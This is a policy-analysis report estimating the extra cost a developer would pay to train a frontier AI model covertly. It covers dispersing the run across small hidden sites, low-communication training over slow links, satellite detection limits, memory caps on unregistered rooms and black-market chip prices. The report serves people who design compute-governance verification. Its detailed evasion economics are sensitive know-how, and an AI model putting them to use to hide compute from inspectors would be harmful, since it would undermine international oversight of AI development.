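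The closest comparison by size is between two cost models. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning and running a 1-gigawatt AI data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt. The earlier model it builds on gave $10.8 million per megawatt for a 100-megawatt data centre, 27% more. The newer model also assumes different servers and updated prices, so size explains only part of the gap, probably a small part. *Methodology*, the notes to Epoch AI's database of data centres, puts construction at $12 billion per gigawatt. At the 13% a year that Epoch AI counts for buildings, that is $1.56 million per megawatt each year. For size alone to explain the $2.3 million gap, buildings would have to cost about two and a half times as much per megawatt at 100 megawatts as at a gigawatt.

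McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* observes that most data center developers repeat the same building across a site and give each copy its own backup systems, so a gigawatt campus can need up to 290 diesel generators. McKinsey thinks better construction methods could save 10–20% of the capital cost, but most developers don't yet get the savings that size could bring. Scattering the same buildings across the country would therefore cost little more per megawatt. Sites under 10 megawatts are smaller than a typical building on such a campus, so they would probably cost somewhat more per megawatt, and 20% seems a fair allowance.

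Even if using many small sites made the buildings cost 20% more, it would add little to the cost of a training run. By Epoch AI's figures, servers and network equipment cost $26 billion per gigawatt. They also wear out faster than buildings, so buildings account for only a fifth of the yearly hardware cost, and a 20% increase in building costs raises hardware costs by 4%. That adds 2.4% to the cost of the run at the reference shares (0.6 for hardware, 0.1 for electricity, 0.3 for staff) and 3.2% at the check shares (0.80, 0.05, 0.15).

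Smaller operators also tend to use more electricity for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumes that at peak the big cloud companies' sites draw 1.2 watts for every watt that reaches the computing equipment, and that other sites draw 1.4. The extra 17% of electricity adds 1.7% to the cost of the run at the reference shares and 0.8% at the check shares. Both cost increases are probably overestimates, because the run's actual electricity bill is much smaller than either share implies.

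### Technicians, guards and spare parts

A post staffed day and night takes about four employees, according to an industry expert whom KPMG interviewed. Another expert said that the same crew can look after 30 to 80 megawatts. For a 30-megawatt site, KPMG puts labour at $2.5 million to $4.5 million a year, depending on the country, and security at around $1 million in most countries. Neither cost rises in proportion to capacity. Security costs less per megawatt mainly on campuses, where several buildings share a gatehouse, patrols and a control room, and scattered sites lose that saving.

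Data centres employ modest numbers of people. Industry representatives told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. *The people challenge* (Ascierto, Brown and colleagues, 2021), a staffing forecast for the Uptime Institute, lists seven kinds of worker, from guards to cooling technicians, whom most sites above 5,000 square feet need around the clock, on site or on call. Covering one post of each kind would take 28 people, or four per post.

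If each of the fourteen hidden sites needs the same crew as a 30-megawatt site, at $5 million a year for labour and security, the fourteen crews cost about $23 million over four months. A crew twice that size at a single campus would cost about $3 million, so splitting adds about $20 million, or 2% of the run's cost. The true extra cost is probably lower, because one person often fills several roles at a small site.

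On-site crews become unaffordable when each site is a single room. Forty rooms of 16 chips each hold about $20 million of hardware. Keeping one technician in each room day and night would take 160 people, who would cost $16 million a year at an illustrative $100,000 each. Rooms that small have to run unattended, and Ascierto and colleagues assume that sites below 5,000 square feet do, with remote support. This saves wages but increases downtime, because a broken server waits until somebody can visit.

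Spare parts follow the same pattern, because a large site can pool them. If 2% of servers are out of order at any time (an illustrative rate), a single campus with 12,500 servers would need about 300 spares, or 2.4%, to have enough nearly all the time. Fourteen separate sites with 890 servers each would need about 30 spares per site, or 3.4%. That difference adds only about 0.5% to the cost of the run. A room with two servers would need one spare, or 50%, so it would be much cheaper to leave a broken server idle until it was repaired. If this tripled the downtime from 2% to 6%, the run would cost about 2.5% more, provided the other machines could keep working.

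### Idle chips

Chips lose value whether or not they are working, so the cost of the work depends on how much of the time they are busy:

Capital cost of a useful chip-hour = purchase price ÷ (hours in the chip's lifetime × utilisation)

At the 2025 price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s in their servers, one chip costs $31,250. If it is used for five years (43,800 hours) at 80% utilisation, each useful hour costs $0.89. At 50% utilisation, each costs $1.43, or 1.6 times as much. The table assumes the declared run reaches 80% and shows what lower utilisation at the hidden sites adds to the cost of the run.

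| Utilisation at the hidden sites | Cost of a useful chip-hour | Premium at shares 0.6 / 0.1 / 0.3 | Premium at shares 0.80 / 0.05 / 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.89 | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | $1.02 | 9% | 11% |
| 60% | $1.19 | 20% | 27% |
| 50% | $1.43 | 36% | 48% |

A shorter hardware lifetime, like lower utilisation, raises the cost of each unit of computing. Epoch AI calculates that if servers and network equipment lasted only three years, the yearly cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre would rise from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion.

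The 80% starting point comes from *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study. They assume 80% for servers that train AI models, with a range of 75–85%, and 20% for servers that answer users' requests. These figures measure the average intensity of computing, which they use to estimate electricity consumption, so they only approximate the share of time that chips are busy. They also say that reliable data are scarce. Epoch AI uses 71%, the average of four estimates. Starting from 71%, a fall to 50% would add 25% to the cost of the run at the reference shares, instead of 36%.

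Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) gives much lower figures, with known training runs reaching between 17% and 55% of their chips' peak speed, and GPT-4 about 34%. A chip can be busy nearly all the time and still fall far short of its peak speed because it spends much of that time waiting for data. This slows both declared and covert runs, and the reference run's conversion from FLOP to dollars already accounts for it.

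Separate sites probably do worse than a single cluster mainly because of faults. Rahman points out that staff can maintain a single cluster's hardware in one place, and that its chips can share memory, which helps a run recover from a breakdown without saving its progress so often. How much separate sites lose to faults depends on whether the run can continue when one of them fails. Suppose each site works 99% of the time and faults strike independently. If any fault stops the whole run, fourteen sites are all working 87% of the time, and a hundred sites only 37%. A developer who would reach 80% utilisation on one campus would reach about 70% with fourteen sites and 50% with 48.

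If the run can continue without the missing site, it loses only that site's share of the work, and utilisation barely falls. Rahman describes recent training methods that tolerate partial hardware failures and a mixture of chip types. In a separate study of training over the internet, Epoch AI lists machines joining and leaving among the main difficulties but expects this won't prevent large runs. A utilisation of 50% is therefore close to a worst case for a competent developer.

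Chips can also sit idle when nothing is broken. A large company can fill the gaps between training runs with experiments or customers' requests, while a hidden site may have only one job. Sites that open at different times also have to wait for each other. If one of the fourteen sites opened every two weeks, the first would wait six months for the last, and the average wait of three months would use up 5% of the chips' lives.

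For fourteen sites, running at 70% utilisation and paying more for buildings, cooling, crews and spares raises the cost of the run by about 16% at the reference shares and 19% at the check shares. Idle chips account for more than half of the increase. The figures exclude the cost of the links between sites.

### Epoch AI's plan for 23 linked sites

Epoch AI's 2025 study has the most detailed public costing of those links. Epoch AI examined whether American developers who can't find enough grid power in one place could spread a single training run over many. Its example uses spare capacity of 300 to 800 megawatts at each of 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern US, with a data centre next to each plant and 4,800 km of dedicated fibre joining them in a ring. Together the sites draw 10 gigawatts and could complete a run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP, more than 150 times the size of the reference run,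 in about 100 days.

Every site holds a full copy of the model. At each training step, the sites divide a large batch of data between them, and each calculates how its portion should change the model's parameters. The sites then exchange and combine these changes, called gradients, update their copies and start the next step. This method works only if the exchange is quick compared with the computing.

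Beyond a certain size, a larger batch adds little to what the model learns from each step. For such a run, Epoch AI estimates this limit at about 1.1 billion tokens (fragments of text), which leaves a little under five seconds for each step. It allows 250 milliseconds, or 5% of that time, for the sites to exchange gradients. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Sending the gradients of a model with 72 trillion parameters takes about 190 milliseconds more at 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The exchange therefore fits within the 250 milliseconds. Even if every chip sat idle during every exchange, the run would finish at most five days late.

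Linking the sites costs $410 million. Laying fibre underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre, and the glass and casing add $6,700 per kilometre, which comes to roughly $290 million for the whole network. The other $120 million buys about 240 switches for each site at $20,000 apiece. The links cost less than 1% of the $90 billion that Epoch AI gives for the buildings, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

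Epoch AI judges the plan feasible on these grounds but doesn't expect developers to prefer it. Each added link can fail, scheduling a run and saving its progress become more complicated, and the developer needs permits and skilled workers in many places at once. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can and to spread a run over many sites mainly above 10 gigawatts.

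### What carries over to a covert run

Distance alone does not prevent a developer, covert or open, from training one model across separate sites. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has already tested this approach on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

The 2025 study does not show that a training run split across many sites could be kept secret, because its sites are not designed to be hidden. The smallest draws about 300 megawatts, thirty times the size at which satellites can reliably find a site. Epoch AI locates data centres for its database from their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and from construction permits, though it says its coverage is weaker below 100 megawatts. The 2025 study does not cover networks of a thousand or more sites, which would need different methods, and notes that very small data centres have little advantage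 "except perhaps for concealing them". Every extra site also gives inspectors another chance to discover the run.

The links between small sites would also cost more relative to the computing, because digging a trench costs the same per kilometre however few chips it serves. At the average spacing in Epoch AI's plan, about 210 km, a ring of fourteen sites would need some 2,900 km of fibre, which would cost about $155 million to lay. That is 15% of the cost of the reference run, compared with a fraction of 1% for the 10-gigawatt cluster. A developer who kept using the fibre for years could spread the cost and charge less than 1% to this run, but the digging would still need permits from many authorities.

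A covert developer is therefore more likely to use ordinary internet connections, which are far too slow for Epoch AI's plan. A business line of 10 gigabits per second could carry the gradients of a model with about 560 million parameters in one second. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion, over 700 times as many. To train a model that size over such lines, the sites would have to exchange updates much less often and compress them heavily, which lowers training efficiency.

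## The cost of training over slow connections

Low-communication training methods let separate sites train one model over ordinary internet lines, but with a lower training efficiency, η.

### How low-communication training works

Epoch AI calculates that if sites exchanged gradients after every step at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in which the sites exchange data much less often. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, a Google study of how the method behaves as models grow, describe it as a loop:

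1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and takes its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, 30 in most of their experiments.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its update.
4. The sites average their updates and change the shared model accordingly, while also carrying on partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
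5. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared model and starts again.

Later versions also compress the updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that at least 70 participants trained together over the internet. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update, rounded to very low precision, and added most of the remainder to its next update. This made each update 146 times smaller. Participants also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400. Sending an uncompressed update to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B over a 10-gigabit line would take 22 minutes, compared with nine seconds at the same compression.

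Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect two groups to use such methods: large companies that link their own data centres, and communities that pool their computers over the internet. A covert developer owns all its hardware, as a company does, so it needn't defend against strangers who submit bad work. But it may have to rely on slow connections, as a community does.

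### Where the efficiency goes

Rahman's estimates come from a simulator. The simulated developer keeps each room within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, connects the rooms at 100 megabits per second, and trains for up to two years. Training efficiency is a product of four factors, each of which would be 1 if nothing were lost:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The factor η_H accounts for the efficiency lost when copies of the model exchange updates infrequently. Between exchanges, the copies drift apart, and each works from an increasingly outdated version of the shared model. The loss grows with the logarithm of the number of steps between exchanges and is smaller for larger models. A model with 250 billion parameters whose copies exchange updates every 50 steps keeps about 91% of its efficiency. In Rahman's simulated runs, this factor reduces efficiency by 2% to 10%.

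Compression (η_comp) reduces training efficiency by only 1%. Rahman first assumed that developers could compress updates 16-fold, then raised the figure to 150-fold when the Covenant-72B results came out.

Divergence between copies, measured by η_rep, causes the largest loss in most runs. Each copy trains on different data and improves in a different way, so the average of two good copies can be worse than either. Rahman compares the copies to walkers descending parallel valleys, where the point midway between them may lie on a hill. The loss grows with the number of copies, and η_rep ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.

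The last factor, η_act, applies only when a copy of the model is too big for one room and is split across several. The rooms must then exchange compressed intermediate results at every step. With eight rooms per copy and conservative assumptions about compression, η_act would be 0.56.

Rahman applies a separate discount, χ (the Greek letter chi), for models that are too small. Each room must hold the whole model unless rooms share a copy, so the memory in a room limits the model's size. Sixteen H100s can hold about 91 billion parameters. If a developer has more computation than a model of that size can use efficiently, it has to overtrain the model, which means training it on more text than is ideal. Charles and colleagues take the ideal to be 20 tokens per parameter, a rule from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model. An overtrained model still improves, but a larger model would have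 reached the same quality with less computation.

The efficiency that belongs in the cost formula is η multiplied by χ.

### What the hardware costs

For each size of run, Rahman searched for the cheapest hardware that would deliver as much useful computation as a single cluster of that size. The costs are purchase prices. The last two columns are calculated from the others and from Rahman's chip prices.

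| Size of run (FLOP) | Hardware cost | η | χ | Computation needed for an equally good model, 1 ÷ (η × χ) | Hardware cost compared with a single cluster, before χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (treaty ban) | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 3.3×10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | $6.3 million | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | $30.7 million | 0.37 | 0.63 | 4.3 times | 3 times |
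| 3.8×10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | $441 million | 0.15 | 0.32 | 20 times | 12 times |
| 10²⁶ (California threshold) | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12 times | 38 times |

Slow connections are hardly an obstacle to a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Two rooms are enough, and losing about a fifth of their computation (an efficiency of 0.78) raises the cost of the run by 20% at the reference shares. A ban at that level can't rely on the cost of dispersal to deter anyone.

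Rahman estimates that a 10²⁵ FLOP training run over slow connections costs about three times as much as one on a single cluster. Lost efficiency accounts for a factor of 2.7, and the rest comes from chips that cost 12% more because they have more memory. In the cost formula, an efficiency (η) of 0.37 gives a premium of about 120%. Including χ lowers the efficiency to 0.23 and raises the premium to about 230%.

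The cost then rises much faster than the size of the run, with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costing 124 times as much as one of 10²⁵. η is slightly higher at 10²⁶ than at 10²⁵, which doesn't fit Rahman's explanation that efficiency falls at large numbers of copies. The number of rooms is a better clue to the cause. It rises from 34 to 4,706, and each room contributes only a fifteenth as much computation, even though its chips are just as fast.

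The most likely explanation is that the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. In the cheapest layout at this size, two rooms share each copy of the model, so every step depends on the connection between them. In the cost formula, this waiting lowers the utilisation, u, but does not change η. Using the table's η of 0.39 and assuming normal utilisation therefore underestimates the hardware cost of a dispersed 10²⁶ run by a factor of about 15.

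A shortage of text would make that run harder still. Training computation is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Using 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with 180 billion parameters, the size in Rahman's design, would therefore take more than 90 trillion tokens, about six times as many as Llama 3.1-405B needed. Rahman concedes that the simulator assumes more fresh text than anyone has yet assembled from the open web, and that repeating text would make the model somewhat worse.

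These results also depend on the speed of the connection, and 100 megabits per second is a deliberately harsh assumption. Rahman repeated the calculation for a 10²⁵ run at other speeds:

| Connection speed | Hardware cost | η |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | $2.79 billion | 0.42 |
| 30 megabits per second | $119 million | 0.15 |
| 100 megabits per second | $30.7 million | 0.37 |
| 300 megabits per second | $18.6 million | 0.54 |
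| 1 gigabit per second | $12.9 million | 0.82 |

At a gigabit per second, the hardware costs only about 1.3 times as much as a single cluster, and the computation needed for an equally good model falls from 4.3 times to 2.3 times. Rahman notes that the price of a fast connection is negligible compared with that of the chips in a room. The threefold cost is therefore a fair estimate for a developer who can get only an ordinary household connection, but too high for one who can get a faster connection. The average American connection, at 310 megabits per second down and 57 up, results in the same $30.7 million cost as the 100-megabit case.

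### Is the quality adjustment too harsh?

The discount for small models, χ, raises the extra computation from 2.7 times to 4.3 times at 10²⁵ FLOP, and from 2.5 times to 12 times at 10²⁶. Rahman thinks the discount is too pessimistic for modestly overtrained models, because developers overtrain on purpose. Over a model's life, answering users' requests generally takes an amount of computation within a factor of ten of what training took, and a small model takes less computation to run. A developer who counts both training and use will therefore train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

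Llama 3.1-405B was trained with 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 39 tokens per parameter, nearly twice the ideal. If declared runs are overtrained by a factor of two, comparing a covert run with an ideal one overstates the gap between covert and declared runs.

The strength of this argument depends on how overtrained the hidden model is. At 10²⁴ FLOP it is overtrained by a factor of 1.3, and the discount is only 2% anyway. At 10²⁵ the factor is seven, which is more than Llama's but perhaps still useful to a developer who plans to run the model heavily. At 10²⁶ it is 51, which nobody would choose. A hidden model may also have fewer users than a public one, which would make its low running costs worth less to its owner. For a 10²⁵ run over slow connections, the true multiple is probably between 2.7 and 4.3, and closer to 4.3 if the developer wants the model for a few demanding tasks.

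Running costs aside, there is reason to expect less than 4.3, because Rahman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given amount of computation, not a given model quality. A developer who cared about quality would pay for more memory and train a larger model. However, the $30.7 million design produces a model only as good as one from 6.4×10²⁴ FLOP of well-proportioned training in one cluster. Among Rahman's designs for 100-megabit lines, the cheapest to pass 10²⁵ FLOP after the adjustment costs $441 million. A design aimed at quality would surely cost less, but nobody has published one.

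### A limit on memory

Rahman recommends limiting an unregistered room to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which would stop evaders from using high-memory chips to train larger models. The largest model that fits in an unregistered room would fall from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. To get equal quality, the evader would need about five times as many rooms, and a 10²⁵ run would cost roughly 50% more.

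*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post that Rahman's institute, MIRI, published a month before the paper, announced the same change to the treaty's definition. It also gives the fivefold increase in rooms, but says the limit "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training "frontier-scale models".

Neither publication explains the difference between 50% and nearly 100%. They may be describing runs of different sizes, since today's frontier models take far more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman's cost figures make that plausible. The cheapest design at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B relies on rooms with 4,000 gigabytes of memory, three times the proposed limit. The next larger design in the results, for a run of GPT-5's size, stays within the limit and costs three times as much per unit of computation. The simulator may also have changed between April and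 May. Until someone publishes the cost at each size, the 50% figure is safer to use, but only for runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP.

The limit wouldn't raise hardware costs at either end of the range, 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, because the cheapest designs there already use rooms with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory. It matters most for runs between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B in size, where evaders gain most from extra memory. Rahman and MIRI both argue that its main value is that evaders would have to hide more rooms.

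### How well experiments support the estimates

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The published results extend these factors to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. Rahman considers it a robust finding that dispersed training can pass the legal thresholds, but sees substantial uncertainty in the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP.

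The best measurements of divergence come from Charles and colleagues, who trained models of many sizes with one, two, four and eight copies, gave each model the ideal amount of text, and compared the results with ordinary training. They measured loss, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion.

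A 1.1% gap in loss matters because a model's loss falls very slowly as computation grows. In these experiments, doubling the computation lowered it by about 3%. Eight copies therefore needed about 2.2 times as much computation as a single cluster to reach the same loss at the smallest model size, and about 1.25 times as much at 2.4 billion parameters.

With four copies, the loss at 2.4 billion parameters was 0.3% higher than with ordinary training, a gap that would take about 6% more computation to close. Charles and colleagues then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller models, and the gaps for four copies were 0.18% and 0.29%. They present these runs as evidence that the method improves with scale, and with two copies it did slightly better than ordinary training. But with four copies the improvement seems to have stopped at 2.4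 billion parameters, perhaps because nobody had tuned the settings for the larger models.

They also fitted a single formula to all their results, in which the loss rises by the same percentage for a given number of copies whatever the size of the model. It implies that 34 copies, the number of rooms in Rahman's 10²⁵ design, need about 2.3 times as much computation as one cluster, an efficiency of 0.44. Rahman's η is 0.37, or about 0.40 for divergence alone, without the small losses from infrequent exchange and compression. The two figures agree well, so the simulator seems to include little adjustment for the gap shrinking as models grow. If the gap keeps shrinking in models with more than 100 billion parameters, Rahman's η is too low.

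Epoch AI has made a rougher estimate from the same data. It estimates that training with eight copies takes about 1.5 times as much computation as training with one, and says a naive extrapolation gives about six times as much for 10,000 sites. By the same rule, the 625 rooms in Rahman's design for a run of Llama's size would need 3.5 times the computation, whereas Rahman's η of 0.15 implies 6.6 times. Epoch AI's rule leaves out the losses from compression and long gaps between exchanges, but those are small, so the two estimates differ mostly in how much computation they assume is lost to divergence. Nobody has tested either estimate with hundreds of copies.

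Charles and colleagues also tested intervals of up to 300 steps between exchanges and trained some models on up to 16 times the ideal amount of text. The loss rose when sites exchanged updates less often, but less so in larger models. With up to four copies of the model, overtraining didn't widen the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training. Both results suggest that the losses in Rahman's model don't make each other worse, at least within the range tested so far.

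#### Covenant-72B

The largest published training run over the internet, Covenant-72B, used about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8×10²³ FLOP by Rahman's count. That is about half the treaty's proposed limit and a twentieth of the European threshold, so no published run over slow connections has yet been large enough to trigger either of the laws now in force.

Each participant contributed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and an average of about 17 participants took part in each exchange. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, the figure was 82% with a model one-seventh the size. The participants had connections of up to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which is faster than Rahman assumes but not unusual for a home. Slow connections therefore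 need not leave chips idle for long, even without the refinement that lets training continue while updates are in transit.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two others trained in ordinary clusters, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's 65-billion-parameter K2.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text (tokens) | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
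| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

Rahman takes this as support for the simulator, because Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B with little more than half the text. But the three models were trained on different data with different recipes, and Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled. They attribute Covenant-72B's lower scores to data and recipe. These differences could also explain its higher scores, since LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and developers have become better at choosing training text. Measuring η would require training the same model on the same text in a single cluster, and nobody has done this for a model close to this size.

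The results were also uneven after further training as a chatbot. Covenant-72B scored well above K2 on following instructions, but below it on school mathematics problems (64 against 79) and difficult reasoning tasks (55 against 70). The cause could again be the training recipe.

On average, 24 of the project's participants were submitting updates at any time, but the system used the work of only 17 because it kept spares ready and rejected contributions that looked poor or dishonest. A covert developer who owned every site could use nearly all the work.

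#### Runs that survive failures

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Google, describes a way to keep training when sites break down. Each group of chips trains without waiting for the others. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that fails loads the current model when it returns.

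In a simulation of failures on a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which breaks down about once a year, eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single cluster that shrinks and regrows around its broken parts. With 150,000 chips, closer to the size of the reference run, the figures were 98% and 88%. A fault at one site therefore doesn't have to stop the whole run, so a run across fourteen sites can avoid the 13% loss of working time that such stoppages would cause. A declared developer can use the same method, however, so it only brings the covert run level with the declared one.

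The method also works with a mixture of chips. In one test, the slowest group of chips was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation. Training still finished with no idle time, and the result was as good as that of a run in which every group waited for the slowest. This helps a developer who has to take whatever chips are available.

In tests with up to 9 billion parameters and eight groups, the models did about as well as ordinarily trained ones. Under heavy simulated failures, a model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 69.7 for ordinary training. But such tests are too coarse to measure η. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the ordinary model's score moved from 76.8 to 78.7 when only the simulated failure rate changed. Variation of that size would hide a 10% or 20% loss in computation, so these results are compatible both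 with the gaps that Charles and colleagues measured and with no gap.

Larger training runs over the internet may soon provide more evidence. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the leading models, but that their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. Another year of 20-fold growth from Covenant-72B would bring an open project close to 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2027. Epoch AI doubts that the largest companies will adopt the method, since they can afford more efficient data centres. It sees gathering enough chips as the main obstacle for everyone else, and a covert developer would face the same obstacle.

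### Fewer, larger sites

Most of the extra cost in Rahman's results comes from limiting every room to 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman notes that costs rise much less if the developer can use larger sites. The reference run, for example, would use fourteen sites, each just small enough to escape reliable detection by satellite. Each site would hold about 7,000 chips, with enough memory for any model the developer might want, so χ would be close to 1. Only fourteen copies would need averaging, a number within the range tested in experiments.

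The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results implies that fourteen copies need about 1.9 times the computation of a single cluster. Extending Epoch AI's estimate to fourteen copies gives 1.7 times. Extending the gap measured at 2.4 billion parameters in the same way, from eight copies to fourteen, gives 1.3 times.

| Computation needed with fourteen copies | η | Premium at shares 0.6 / 0.1 / 0.3 | Premium at shares 0.80 / 0.05 / 0.15 |
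|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.75 | 23% | 28% |
| 1.7 times | 0.60 | 47% | 57% |
| 1.9 times | 0.54 | 60% | 73% |

The lower figures assume that large models lose no more to divergence than a model with 2.4 billion parameters did. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, 160 times as many as the largest model Charles and colleagues trained. Their results for eight copies suggest that the loss would be smaller at that size, while their results for four copies suggest it would stay about the same.

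## The price of chips bought outside official records

The estimates for fourteen slowly linked sites assume that a covert developer pays the normal price for its chips, but chips that appear in no official record may cost more. Hardware is 60% of the cost of the reference run, so a 50% mark-up on chips adds 30% to the total, or $300 million. Electricity would have to cost four times the normal price to add as much.

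The table gives the premium at other hardware prices. The last column combines each price with a training efficiency of 0.6, the middle estimate for fourteen sites.

| Hardware price relative to normal (a) | Premium at shares 0.6 / 0.1 / 0.3 | Premium at shares 0.80 / 0.05 / 0.15 | Premium at shares 0.6 / 0.1 / 0.3 with η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 9% | 12% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 40% | 97% |
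| 2 | 60% | 80% | 147% |
| 3 | 120% | 160% | 247% |
| 4 | 180% | 240% | 347% |

The best evidence on the size of the mark-up comes from China, where dealers sell Nvidia's most powerful chips despite a US ban.

### Prices in China

Dealers quote a price for a whole server, which usually holds eight chips. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, and Finviz's *Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market* each give a price for an older model. Reports on the B300, which Nvidia began shipping in September 2025, cover a full year. The earliest prices are in a Reuters story that The Standard published as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* gives the Financial Times's figures for June 2026, and *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation of the dealers by the Chinese magazine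 Caijing, covers September and October. The latest prices come from the Washington Post, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, and from the South China Morning Post, cited in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026).

| Date | Server | Price in China | Price in the US | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
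| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan | | 1.5 | DIGITIMES |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan | $500,000 | 1.1–1.2 | The Standard |
| January 2026 | H200 | 2.3 million yuan | | 1.5 | Finviz |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan | Nearly $400,000 | 2.8 | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | B300 | Over 15 million yuan | $550,000 | 4.1 | Caijing |
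| October 2026 | B300 | Over 17 million yuan | $550,000 | 4.6 | Caijing |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6 | Tom's Hardware |
| Early December 2026 | B300 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–4 | Freedom Bunker |

These are asking prices, and people in the trade warned that many online sellers could be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months looking for a B300 in Shenzhen without completing a deal. The December price is better supported, since three resellers told the South China Morning Post that it had held for several weeks.

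The American price is almost as uncertain. The last two rows of the table list nearly the same Chinese price, but one has a ratio of 5–6 and the other 2.5–4. The lower ratio looks more reliable because it is based on current sale listings. The $500,000–600,000 in the other row is an estimate by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, according to The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of the Washington Post's report.

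The ratios compare purchase prices, but the cost formula counts only the value that chips lose during a run. A Chinese developer who bought a B300 server in late 2025 for 4 million yuan could have trained on it for a year and sold it for several times as much. One who buys at 22 million yuan risks a loss, because the price would drop by 60–75% if controls ended and Chinese prices fell to the American level. Rents are a better measure of the cost of using the chips. The Financial Times found in June that Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones, a much smaller gap than in purchase prices. But a covert developer may be unable to rent, since the chips' owner would have records of the contract.

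### How many chips get through

The Financial Times estimated that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in three months of 2025, according to 3DTested's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in USD1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. At the B200 price of that summer, that would have bought 2,000 to 2,400 servers, or 16,000 to 19,000 chips. Each B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so three months of smuggling would have supplied at least a third of the chips in the reference run.

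American prosecutors allege a trade of similar size. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. By November, the US government had charged 17 people in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to press reports cited by The Insider. Prosecutors have not charged it. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people over 130 B300 servers, which hold about 1,000 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

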